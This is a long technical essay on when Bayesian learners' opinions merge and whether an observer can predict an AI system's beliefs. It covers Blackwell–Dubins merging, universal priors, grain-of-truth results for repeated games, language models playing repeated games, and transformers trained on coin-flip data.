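When the observations are not independent, two priors can be partly compatible. Any prior P is a mixture of a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to another prior Q and a part that is orthogonal to Q. Nielsen and Stewart call the weight of the first part, δ, the degree of absolute continuity. Under their "Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law", a learner with prior P gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to the distance between them tending to 1. The learner gives probability zero to every other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or oscillating forever.

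To see why, suppose a coin with bias δ decides which part of the mixture produces the data. If the compatible part does, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. If the orthogonal part does, some event has probability 1 under that part and probability 0 under Q, and conditioning never moves a probability away from 0 or 1.

The observer in the previous section who considered all biases equally likely, and faced a system certain that the bias was below 1/2, is an example with δ = 1/2. The law explains why every distance in that simulation ended near 0 or near 1. It also implies that a learner who is certain of merging must have δ = 1, which is absolute continuity. Kalai and Lehrer had already proved this converse, and Nielsen and Stewart extend it to more general kinds of evidence.

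They regard the law as a sign that the classical result is fragile, since absolute continuity fails even when one learner gives probability 0.000001 to an event and the other gives it zero. But the law also limits the effect of such a failure. If that event accounts for the whole orthogonal part, δ is 0.999999, and the first learner still assigns that probability to merging with the second. An observer can therefore tolerate a small failure of absolute continuity, but she cannot calculate δ without knowing a good deal about the system's prior.

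### Questions that the data never settle

Nielsen and Stewart's law assumes that the evidence is *complete*, meaning an endless record would settle every question the learners have opinions about. Some questions would stay unsettled even with an endless record.

Suppose the town's rain gauge breaks down on one day in ten, leaving a blank in the record. One hypothesis is that all the blank days were wet, and another is that all were dry. Both give the same probability to every possible record of wet days, dry days and blanks. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the record. Here that ratio is always 1, so the odds never change. If one learner starts with probability 0.9 for the first hypothesis and 0.1 for the second, and another starts with the reverse, both keep those probabilities forever. They may come to agree about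 everything the gauge will ever show, but their probabilities that the blank days were wet will still differ by 0.8.

Neither learner is dogmatic, since each gives both hypotheses a positive probability. Their joint priors over records and hypotheses can be mutually absolutely continuous. They keep disagreeing because no observation bears on which hypothesis is true.

The same can happen with any belief about something unobserved, such as an unrecorded event, a hidden cause, or what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The learners will agree about the blank days if they both treat those days as ordinary days in the same town. But that link between recorded and unrecorded days is an assumption they cannot test against the record. Even with a complete list of the system's data, an observer therefore cannot tell which assumption the system makes. She might find out by asking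 it, and if it honestly reports 0.9, she can expect the same answer after any amount of further gauge data.

Two learners who agree now can still disagree after the next observation. Nielsen and Stewart give an example with an event G, to which one learner gives probability 0.1 and the other 0.9. Both are about to see the toss of a coin that they believe is fair and independent of G. Before the toss, both give probability 1/2 to the statement that G and heads "match", meaning that both occur or neither does. If the coin lands heads, the statement is true exactly when G occurs, so their probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, they become 0.9 and 0.1. An observer who predicted the system's belief in a match perfectly before the toss could therefore be off by 0.8 afterward, even though both saw the coin land.

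An endless stream of evidence can have the same effect if the learners are unsure how to interpret it. Suppose both learners give probability 1/2 to some theory, and an instrument reports every day whether the theory is true. The first learner gives probability 0.9 to the instrument being right two days out of three and 0.1 to its being wrong two days out of three. The second learner reverses these probabilities. They always make the same forecasts of the reports. But if two thirds of the reports favour the theory, the first learner's probability for it tends to 0.9 and the second's to 0.1. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz have shown that even very small uncertainty about how signals relate to what they signal can leave substantial disagreement in the long run.

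The same evidence can also move two learners' beliefs in opposite directions. In Nielsen and Stewart's example, two polling experts learn which candidates won the primaries of two parties. One expert's probability that the first party will win the general election falls from 5/12 to 1/3, while the other's rises from 7/12 to 2/3. The first expert had considered the winner of that party's primary its weaker candidate, while the second had considered her the stronger one. Two learners move apart in this way exactly when the one who already thought a statement more probable considers the evidence more likely if the statement is true than if it is false, and the other considers it less likely. An observer therefore can't predict even the direction in which evidence will move a system's belief without knowing what the system takes the evidence to indicate.

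### Evidence that nobody is certain of

Conditioning treats an observation as certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases where it isn't. Suppose the learner who gives the even town probability 1/4 reads a smudged entry in the weather record and comes to think, with probability 0.8, that the day was dry. If it was dry, the even town has probability 1/3, and if it was wet, 1/5. *Jeffrey conditioning* takes the average of these, weighted by the new probabilities of a dry and a wet day:

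0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/5 ≈ 0.31.

The rule doesn't specify where the 0.8 comes from, so two learners who read the same smudge may use different numbers.

Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extended the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to evidence that is uncertain but "solid". Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* gives the conditions. At every stage the two learners must assign the same new probabilities to the possible observations, so both must read the smudge as 0.8. One prior must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other, as before, and the updates must never give a large probability to events whose prior probability was extremely small. The learners' probabilities must also have the *martingale property*, which means that a learner's current probability equals the probability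 it expects to have later. Ordinary conditioning guarantees this, but Jeffrey's rule doesn't, because it would let a learner become more confident that a day was dry each time it looked at the same smudge.

Merging is not guaranteed when the evidence is "fluid", as when two learners agree on the strength of the evidence but not on the resulting probability. Suppose both take the smudge to favour a dry day by four to one. The undecided learner started with odds of 3 to 5 for a dry day and now has 12 to 5, or about 0.71. A learner who is certain that the town is even started at 1/2 and now has 0.8. Huttegger concludes that consensus nearly always emerges in some important special cases, but that lasting disagreement between rational learners is to be expected in many others. An observer who relies on the extended theorem must therefore know both what the evidence was and how confident the system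 became in each piece of it.

### Priors that are only finitely additive

Savage's axioms allow a learner to assign probability zero to each of a countable infinity of possibilities, such as the whole numbers, and probability one to all of them together. Such a prior is *finitely additive* but not countably additive. Pomatto and colleagues use one to construct a disagreement that no amount of data reduces.

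In a simple version, one learner gives probability 1/2 to a coin being fair forever, and 1/2 to its being fair up to some unknown flip and showing 0 on every flip after that. This learner gives each particular flip probability zero of being the point of change. The change therefore has probability zero of coming within any fixed number of flips, so every finite record is as probable as it would be with a fair coin and is no evidence for or against the change. A second learner is certain that the coin is fair forever, and this prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the first learner's. After any number of flips, the second learner is still certain that 1 will appear infinitely often, and the first still gives this probability 1/2.

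The two learners nevertheless give every finite run of flips the same probability. An observer who had only one of these priors could forecast all the other learner's beliefs about the next thousand flips without error, so the failure matters to her only if she wants to know what that learner believes about the infinite future. If the learner's prior were countably additive, its probabilities for finite runs would determine those beliefs too. Pomatto and colleagues show that many finitely additive priors can agree on every finite run and still differ about infinite ones.

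Finite additivity has a larger effect when forecasters can bluff. Pomatto and colleagues consider an expert who announces a probability for every event and a tester who wants to expose ignorant experts. If the expert may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms permit, an ignorant expert can find a suitable way to choose an opinion at random and be almost as likely to pass any test as an honest, informed one. If the tester accepts only opinions that merge with every compatible opinion, the tester can use a test that no ignorant expert is guaranteed a good chance of passing.

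### An observer who has seen less than the system

So far both parties have had the same data. An observer of a real system will often have seen only part of what it has. Suppose she gives some statement probability 0.3, while the system has the same evidence and more, and she trusts it to use the evidence well. In other words, if she learned that the system's probability was x, she would adopt x herself. Her own probability must then equal the average of the values she thinks the system's might have. She might, for example, give probability 1/4 to the system being at 0.9 and 3/4 to its being at 0.1:

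1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.3.

The observer's own probability, 0.3, is also her expected value for the system's probability, although the system's actual probability is either 0.9 or 0.1. Guessing 0.3 would minimize her expected squared error, but she would be off by 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Because the expected value is 0.3, the chance that the system's probability is 0.9 or higher can be at most 1/3.

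This is close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of *epistemic efficiency*. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict directional biases in its estimates. If the observer expected the system's probability to average 0.4 while hers was 0.3, she would be predicting that it was too high. If she considered the system efficient, she would have to raise her own probability to 0.4. She can therefore infer the average of the system's possible beliefs from its efficiency, but not how far they spread around that average.

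Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes a related point about actions. Someone who could predict every move by Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could play as well as it did by making the same moves. But even a weak player could predict that Deep Blue would probably win. The article compares Deep Blue with a hypothetical "RandomBlue", which picks its moves at random, using the probabilities that an onlooker gives to Deep Blue's moves. The onlooker has the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but would suspect that a surprising move by Deep Blue had an advantage the onlooker had missed, while one by RandomBlue was probably just bad.

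The observer can make the same comparison with probabilities. Suppose a device prints 0.9 with chance 1/4 and 0.1 with chance 3/4, using only a random number. Her forecast of its output would be the same as her forecast of the system's. Her own probability rises to 0.9 if the system outputs 0.9, but stays at 0.3 if the device prints 0.9. An output can therefore be hard to predict because it depends on evidence she lacks, or because it depends on nothing relevant, and her forecast alone doesn't distinguish the two. She may also be able to calculate a system's probability exactly without wanting to adopt it, if she thinks the system has reasoned badly from evidence she knows. The argument about Deep Blue doesn't rule this out.

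As QuantEcon explains, the agents in Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem have a common prior and private information, while those in Blackwell and Dubins's have different priors and common information. Aumann proved that if the agents' probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on, the probabilities must be equal. The theorem doesn't help the observer forecast the system's probability, because it applies only once she knows that probability. It also requires a common prior, which she usually has no reason to assume.

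### Betting against both forecasters

One argument for merging is that learners who disagree forever cannot both be good forecasters. Vovk's version of the theorem, described in the previous section, supports this. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, Vovk (2024) calls it Jeffreys's law, after Harold Jeffreys, and works out how the bettor, whom he names Sceptic, should bet. Sceptic starts with one dollar against each forecaster and may never go into debt.

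Sceptic can bet against the forecasters who are certain of 0.30 and 0.75 so that a dollar staked against the first becomes $1.77 on heads and $0.67 on tails, and a dollar staked against the second becomes $0.71 on heads and $1.87 on tails. The first bet is fair according to the first forecaster's probability, since 0.30 × 1.77 + 0.70 × 0.67 is 1, and the second is fair according to the second's. Whichever way the coin lands, the product of Sceptic's two holdings grows by a factor of about 1.25, which is 1 divided by the square of the affinity 0.893. If each holding starts at a dollar, at least one must be worth $85,000 or more after 100 flips. If exactly half the flips were heads, Sceptic would have about $5,000 from the first forecaster and more than a million dollars from the second, which would be evidence against both.

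When the forecasts cover the whole future, Sceptic waits until the two forecasters differ by more than a chosen amount, then bets on a block of coming observations long enough to reveal the difference. He repeats this as often as he can. By combining such strategies for ever smaller differences, he guarantees that at least one forecaster is discredited unless their forecasts converge. The result doesn't assume absolute continuity. The forecasters may announce any probabilities they like at each step, so they need not condition on the data or even have priors. An observer could therefore apply the result to a system that doesn't learn as a Bayesian would.

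Vovk considers it a serious limitation that this result implies nothing about any finite stage, and he sees no obvious way to remove it. But he gives an explicit bound for next-step forecasts. Sceptic can ensure that the natural logarithms of his holdings against the two forecasters add up to at least the sum of the squared differences between their forecasts so far. If he uses this strategy and neither holding ever exceeds $1,000, the next-step forecasts can have differed by 0.1 or more at most 1,381 times, however long the record is.

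The bound lets an observer predict a system without knowing its prior. If she forecasts well, and has good reason to think that the system does too, her next-step probabilities will usually be close to the system's. But she can't tell from the bound when the exceptions will come, and they could all fall on the questions that interest her most. The bound also doesn't help with questions like the one about the blank days, where no outcome ever settles the bets. Vovk notes a similar problem for forecasters who never treat any observation as certain. If each repeats its original forecast of the whole sequence, Sceptic's money never changes, however much the forecasters disagree.

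If the system forecasts badly, Sceptic's winnings show that its probabilities are poor but not what they are. An observer can also refute a system's forecasts and still predict them perfectly. Suppose a forecaster says 0.30 for every flip of a coin with bias 0.75. The data will discredit the forecaster, and an observer who knows the bias will never agree with it. But once she knows that the forecaster is certain of 0.30, she can predict its belief about every later flip exactly.

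## Universal priors and learners that must predict each other

The learners who were certain of 0.30 and 0.75 never agreed because neither gave the other's hypothesis any probability. A prior that gives some probability to every process a computer could simulate would seem to prevent this. The possibilities the observer allows for would then include the system's expectations, whatever program the system runs.

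### A mixture over every computable process

Take a list of processes P₁, P₂, P₃, … that might generate the data, and give each a positive weight so that the weights add up to one. The mixture ξ gives a finite record x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x) + …

The undecided learner in the weather example had a prior of this kind, and the result for its mixture of two towns extends to a mixture over any list of processes. If a process P has positive weight w, then ξ(x) is at least wP(x), so P is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, stresses that this requires little else. The observations need not be independent, and the process may change irreversibly, as a climate might after a massive volcanic eruption.

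Hutter considers the most severe restriction to be that the processes must fit on a list. The possible biases of a coin cannot be listed, and no single prior merges strongly with all of them, as Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A process is *computable* if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision, and these processes can be listed because programs can. A coin with bias 0.65 is computable, so a mixture over all computable processes gives it positive weight and merges strongly with it, which the sceptic's smooth prior could not do. If no program can compute the bias, strong merging fails, but Leike shows that forecasts of the near future still become accurate, except at increasingly rare times.

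The weight w also limits the mixture's total error. Dividing P(x) by both sides of the inequality and taking logarithms gives

ln [P(x) / ξ(x)] ≤ ln(1/w).

The probability of a record is the product of its next-step probabilities, so the left side is a sum with one term for each observation. Given the record so far, the expected value of each term under P is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two next-step forecasts, which is never negative and is zero only if the forecasts agree. The expected divergences therefore add up to at most ln(1/w), however long the record becomes.

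For a process with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit on the expected total divergence is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The squared total variation distance between two forecasts is at most half their divergence, so the squared next-step distances have an expected sum of at most 347. The mixture's forecast can therefore be off by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times on average over the endless record. That is few compared with the 260 billion tokens talkie was trained on. But the limit grows with the length of the description, and for a weight of 2 to the power of minus one billion, it would allow about 35 billion such errors.

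Hutter gives a simpler argument for processes without randomness, each of which predicts a single endless record. Suppose a learner always guesses the next observation that has the most total weight among the theories not yet ruled out. With binary data, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true process keeps its weight w, so the learner can make at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses, which is 1,000 for a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A learner that always follows the simplest surviving theory may do much worse. If the true theory is the millionth on the list and the weights fall in proportion to 1/i², the first learner makes at most about 40 wrong guesses and the second up to 999,999.

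Like Vovk's bound, these limits leave open when the errors will occur. Suppose a learner gives probability 1/2 to rain every day forever and 1/2 to a million wet days followed by endless drought, and the second theory is true. For a million days the learner's next-day forecasts are perfect, but it still gives the drought only probability 1/2. It then makes one bad forecast and is right forever after. Counting wrong guesses can also hide disagreement. In one of Leike's examples, two forecasters predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. One always gives probability 1/3 to the next digit being 1, and the other always gives 1/4. Both always guess 0, so an observer who saw only their guesses would never notice that their probabilities differ.

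### What a universal prior gives the observer

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to choose the weights. His prior M is defined using a *universal machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, with fair coin flips as its input. M gives a record the probability that the machine's output begins with that record. The coin flips produce any particular k-bit program with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a process with a 1,000-bit description has a weight of at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Shorter programs get more weight, but every program that could have produced the record contributes. Leike shows that M merges strongly with every computable process.

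An observer with this prior would no longer need to know the system's prior. Any program that gives a probability for the next observation after every possible record defines a prior Q, even if it does not update by Bayes' rule internally. Since Q is computable, M gives it positive weight. An unknown 32-bit random seed in the program would add at most 32 bits to the description, or about 22 nats to the limit on total error.

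With a universal prior, the observer no longer has to worry that she has ruled out the system's expectations. But as before, the guarantee covers only records that look the way the system expects.

M depends on the choice of universal machine. If the observer's machine differs from the system's, she can run any program written for the system's machine by adding an interpreter of some fixed length c. Each program is then c bits longer on her machine, so her prior gives each record at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that the system's prior gives it. An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, so the two priors agree up to a constant factor.

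That factor can be enormous. For an interpreter of 100,000 bits, which is 12.5 kilobytes, the same calculation allows about 3.5 million next-step differences of 0.1 or more. No limit covers all machines. For example, a universal machine could copy its random input to its output unless the input begins with a trillion zeros, in which case it runs the rest as a program. Its prior is almost entirely that of a fair coin. After a hundred billion wet days in a row, this prior would still give rain a probability of almost exactly 1/2 on the next day. Leike concludes that the constant rules out any finite-time guarantee that is independent of the machine.

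The Blackwell–Dubins theorem also does not apply directly to two universal priors, because it requires proper probability measures and M is only a *semimeasure*. The probabilities that M gives to the one-symbol extensions of a record can add up to less than its probability for the record itself, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Leike describes one repair, due to Péter Gács, that counts only the programs whose output never ends and divides the result by a constant. Two universal priors repaired this way still agree up to a constant factor, so they merge. This argument does not cover another repair, which rescales the probabilities at every step. But if the data come from a computable process, both original priors merge with that process and so with each other.

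A more serious problem is that no program can compute M. For any program that forecasts a binary sequence, one can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the symbol the first gives the lower probability. The second program's output is a computable sequence, yet the forecaster never gives its next symbol a probability above 1/2. M's forecasts on any computable sequence tend to certainty, so M cannot be such a forecaster. The mixture over all computable processes is therefore not itself a computable process, and neither the observer nor any system she studies can have it as a prior. A computable substitute, the *speed prior*, gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Leike reports that its near-term forecasts become accurate, again except at ever rarer times, for any process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

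### The records on which forecasts merge

The theorem guarantees merging with probability one but doesn't identify the exceptional records on which merging fails. Zaffora Blando's condition for strong merging used algorithmic randomness to compare two priors. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) uses algorithmic randomness to describe the individual records on which next-step forecasts converge.

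They consider computable priors that give every finite binary record a positive probability. One of their compatibility conditions requires the total expected divergence between two learners to be finite. A mixture and any of its components meet this condition, because the total is at most ln(1/w), where w is the component's weight in the mixture. A stricter version also requires the total to be computable. Even when the expected total is finite, the divergences along a particular record might add up to infinity. The main result characterises two standard kinds of random sequence as, roughly, those along which the divergences between compatible learners have a finite sum, which makes the learners' next-step forecasts converge.

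The two kinds are *Martin-Löf random* and *Schnorr random* sequences. A Martin-Löf random sequence passes every statistical test in a broad class that programs can carry out. A Schnorr random sequence need only pass the tests in that class whose strictness a program can also calculate. The proof uses the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two learners assign to the record. At each step, the expected growth of this logarithm equals the divergence between their forecasts.

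An exceptional record therefore has some regularity that a program could detect and to which the learner gave probability zero. But the observer cannot tell from a finite record whether she has an exceptional one, since every finite record is the beginning of some random sequence. The result concerns computable priors, and Solomonoff's prior, M, behaves differently. Leike cites work by Tor Lattimore and Hutter showing that M can fail to merge with a computable process on some sequences that are Martin-Löf random for that process, though such sequences together have probability zero under it.

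### When the data are another learner's moves

If two programs set prices for competing shops every morning, each may choose its price by predicting the other's. In that case, the data each program learns from depend on what the other has learned, whereas the result of a coin flip does not depend on anyone's forecast.

In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer gave conditions under which such learners come to predict each other. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) present this theorem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. It applies to players who repeat the same game forever and see all of each other's moves. A *strategy* gives the probabilities of a player's next action after every possible history of moves. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies, conditions it on the moves so far, and plays a best reply to its current beliefs, with future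 payoffs discounted. The players know their own payoffs but need not know anyone else's or assume the others are rational.

Suppose each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. (It is enough for the true distribution of play to be absolutely continuous with respect to each player's expectations.) By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, each player's forecasts then merge with the true probabilities of play. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players also eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy. This happens because each player best-responds to its beliefs, and once those beliefs are nearly correct, its strategy is nearly a best response to the others' actual play.

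The beliefs need to be correct only about what actually happens in the game. A player who never tries a price cut may remain wrong forever about how a rival would respond to one.

The error bound also applies here. If a player's prior gives a rival's actual strategy probability 1/100, the total expected divergence of its forecasts of that rival's moves is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The same limit applies to an outside observer with the same prior and record of play. The bound requires the prior to include the actual strategy, which is harder to arrange for learners than for coins. A player's strategy depends on its prior over the others' strategies, so the priors must include strategies that are best replies to such priors. Finding a large set of strategies for which this works is the *grain-of-truth problem*.

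Small sets of strategies that contain best replies to beliefs about their own members are easy to find. Wyeth and colleagues give Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the set cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. The strategies differ only in when, if ever, they defect first. If a player is almost sure that the other will first defect in round 10, the best reply may be to defect from round 9, which is also in the set. The set therefore contains such replies, but it covers only one kind of behaviour in one known game.

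### Why broad priors and optimal play conflict

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that the problem has no solution under four conditions that look reasonable. First, the players must learn to predict each other. Second, the set of strategies must stay the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions. Third, for any randomising strategy in the set, the set must also contain a deterministic one that only picks actions the randomising strategy plays with more than some fixed minimum probability. Fourth, the set must contain at least an approximate best reply to each player's beliefs.

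The game of *matching pennies* shows the conflict most simply. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player's best reply to its beliefs is a deterministic strategy. Swapping heads and tails in that strategy gives the second player a strategy that always shows the opposite coin. If the first player learned to predict this opponent, it could win nearly every round, but its own strategy loses every round. So either the first player cannot learn to predict the opponent or its strategy is not a best reply. The condition on randomising strategies lets Nachbar extend the argument to players who randomise. His result covers many games in which, as here, an opponent who can predict a player's action can hold that player to a lower payoff than an opponent who can only mix actions.

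The previous argument used the same construction to show that every computable forecaster fails. Here the opponent replaces the program that outputs the less likely symbol.

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle, also in matching pennies. They add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. Suppose the first player gets 1.003 points for matching on heads and 1 point for matching on tails. If this player cares only about the current round, it is indifferent between heads and tails when it assigns a probability of 1/2.003, or about 0.49925, to the opponent playing heads. At any other probability it prefers one of them. Only countably many histories are possible, and the player's prior assigns one forecast to each, so the chance that the random payoffs produce an exact tie after even one of them is zero.

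Rational players therefore do not randomise. But if both choose definite actions and both learn to predict each other, each should be able to win nearly every round, which is impossible. According to Wyeth and colleagues' summary of the result, for almost all the altered payoffs, the players neither learn to predict each other nor approach a Nash equilibrium.

An outside observer is in a better position than the players. If she knows both priors and both sets of payoffs, and can do the calculations, she can predict every move, because neither player chooses at random. She isn't playing against them, so her forecast doesn't affect what they do. Learning their strategies from the moves alone, with a prior like theirs, would be much harder.

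### Players who share an oracle

Two players who try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proposed stopping this regress with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When asked whether a program will output heads with a probability above 1/2, the oracle answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly 1/2.

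A program can ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output heads than tails, then output tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong about this program. A reflective oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs heads with probability 1/2, and both answers are permissible. If a program may never produce an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, which removes the semimeasure problem described above.

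In 2016 Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein used such oracles to build a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. It contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including every computable one. Programs can be listed, so some mixture gives every strategy in the set positive weight, and this mixture is also in the set. A program can find a best reply to the mixture by querying the oracle about which action has the higher expected payoff. If two actions are tied, the oracle's random answer determines how the player mixes them.

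Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide a correct one. Bayesian players who use the mixture as their prior converge to approximately a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing heads and tails about equally often.

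Both impossibility results depend on assumptions that this construction violates. Nachbar requires every randomising strategy to have a deterministic counterpart. But one strategy in the set uses the oracle to contradict the first program on the list in round 1, the second in round 2, and so on. Every deterministic program differs from it in some round, so it has no deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can be any real number in some range. The games here come from a countable class, and the oracle can adjust the values of two actions until they are exactly equal.

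The same authors also consider players who do not know which game they are playing. A Bayesian player may avoid an action it believes to be dangerous and so never find out that it is safe. To encourage exploration, the players use *Thompson sampling*, in which each player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is an approximate best reply tends to one. These strategies are also *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to them, but there may be no way to compute how close a given approximation is.

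All of these results assume that the players use the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and they may differ in how they settle ties and complete unfinished programs. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption for people in general, but suggest that it may suit members of a common culture. To apply the theorem to two AI systems, an observer would need a reason to think that both handle ties and unfinished programs in the same way.

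*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that also have beliefs about their own future actions. Such an agent can treat its own actions as evidence about what a similar agent will do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. But an agent playing against a copy of itself has a reason to cooperate if it expects the copy to do whatever it does. Meulemans and colleagues show that, given a grain of truth, their agents approach a different kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best reply to beliefs that may link its own actions with the others'. An observer who expected Nash play from two copies of one system could therefore be wrong even if the copies predicted each other perfectly.

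### Language models in repeated games

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies this theory to language models that act on behalf of buyers and sellers. These models do not reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, so Kang assumes that each one samples a hypothesis about its opponent from its current beliefs and plays a best reply to that hypothesis. An agent that gives probability 0.7 to a cooperative opponent and 0.3 to a hostile one would play its best reply to the cooperative one 70 percent of the time. As evidence accumulates and one hypothesis becomes much more probable than the others, the agent's behaviour approaches a best reply to its beliefs as a whole.

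Kang proves that agents of this kind eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games, without being specially trained to do so. A version of the result covers agents who must also learn their own payoffs from noisy observations. For agents who look only one round ahead, Kang proves only that they approach an equilibrium of the single-round game. They should therefore fail to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards.

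The theorem excludes games in which every player would get less by committing to one action, with the opponents responding optimally, than the lowest payoff the opponents could hold that player to by mixing their actions. In matching pennies, for example, a player who commits to heads or tails gets 0 points, while an opponent who mixes evenly can hold the player only to 1/2. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the game in which Nachbar's and Foster and Young's difficulties are clearest.

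Kang's proof assumes a grain of truth, meaning that each agent's beliefs already allow for the way the others will play. Wyeth and colleagues instead construct a set of strategies with this property. Kang's proof also requires the agents to update their beliefs roughly as Bayesians would, and Kang cites earlier research on how language models learn from prompts to support this.

The experiment used Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to a contest between marketing promotions. Kang compared the model's ordinary play with two procedures. In the first, the model predicted the opponent's next action and responded to it. In the second, it sampled a hypothesis about the opponent's whole strategy and planned ahead. Kang reports that the results agreed with the theory, including the predicted difference between looking one round ahead and planning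 further.

This tests the theorem's consequences but doesn't confirm the grain of truth itself, because agents could reach an equilibrium for other reasons, such as training data that discussed the prisoner's dilemma. The model also played only against copies of itself using the same procedure. Two copies seem more likely to allow for each other's strategies than two models from competing companies, the case that motivates the paper.

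Even if the assumption holds, an observer who knows that two agents will approach an equilibrium may not know which one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma between players who are patient enough, permanent defection and cooperation backed by the threat of defection are both Nash equilibria. The agents' initial beliefs about each other can affect which one they reach.

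## A small transformer trained on a known random process

Kang had to assume that each agent's beliefs accounted for how the others would play. An observer can avoid such assumptions by generating the training data herself. Suppose her computer draws a coin's bias at random, flips that coin a few hundred times, then draws a new bias and starts again. She trains a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each flip from the flips before it. She knows the process that generated every sequence, which nobody knows for a corpus like talkie's. If an observer can ever predict a trained network's beliefs from its evidence alone, she should be able to do it here.

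### Why log loss rewards Bayesian forecasts

Training reduces the network's *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observation that actually came next. Take all the sequences that begin with some record, and let p be the share in which a 1 follows. If the network gives a 1 probability q after that record, its average loss there is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q equals p. The excess over the minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section.

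Suppose the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first flip is a 1. Coins with a high bias produce a first 1 more often, so they are over-represented among the sequences that begin this way, and two thirds of those sequences continue with another 1. A network that assigns probability 1/2 to another 1 has an average loss of 0.693, compared with 0.838 if it assigns 0.9 and 0.637 if it assigns 2/3. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would also assign 2/3, although training never applies Bayes' rule.

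The same holds for any process that first draws a hidden task from a prior and then generates data from that task. The best answer after each record is the *posterior predictive* probability, the average of the tasks' forecasts weighted by each task's probability given the record. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, call a transformer trained on such data a *Bayes-filtered transformer*. With unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation, its outputs would equal the posterior predictive probabilities.

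The observer could then calculate the network's beliefs by hand. A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). After 32 flips with 5 ones and 27 zeros, it becomes Beta(6, 28), so the network should assign probability 6/34, or about 0.176, to a 1 on the next flip, regardless of the order of the first 32. If that flip is a 1, the probability of a 1 on the following flip should rise to 7/35, or 0.2.

### Recovering a prior from generated flips

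A real network only approximates this ideal. Aswadi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on the coin process for 100,000 steps. Each step used 128 sequences of 511 flips, for a total of about 6.5 billion flips. They then tested the transformer with *predictive Monte Carlo*, a method that Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced in Bayesian statistics.

The method starts from a prompt, such as the 32 flips above. The network gives a probability for the next flip, and the computer draws a flip with that probability and adds it to the record. These two steps repeat 450 times. The share of ones in the completed record counts as one sample of the coin's bias. The whole process is repeated a thousand times, and the histogram of the samples estimates the network's posterior. If the prompt is empty, the histogram estimates its prior.

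This works because of a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If a forecaster assigns the same probability to every reordering of a sequence, whatever its length, then its forecasts are those of a Bayesian with some prior over the bias, and the long-run share of ones is a draw from that prior. Stopping after 450 flips adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017 for a coin with bias 0.176, compared with 0.064 for the Beta(6, 28) posterior itself.

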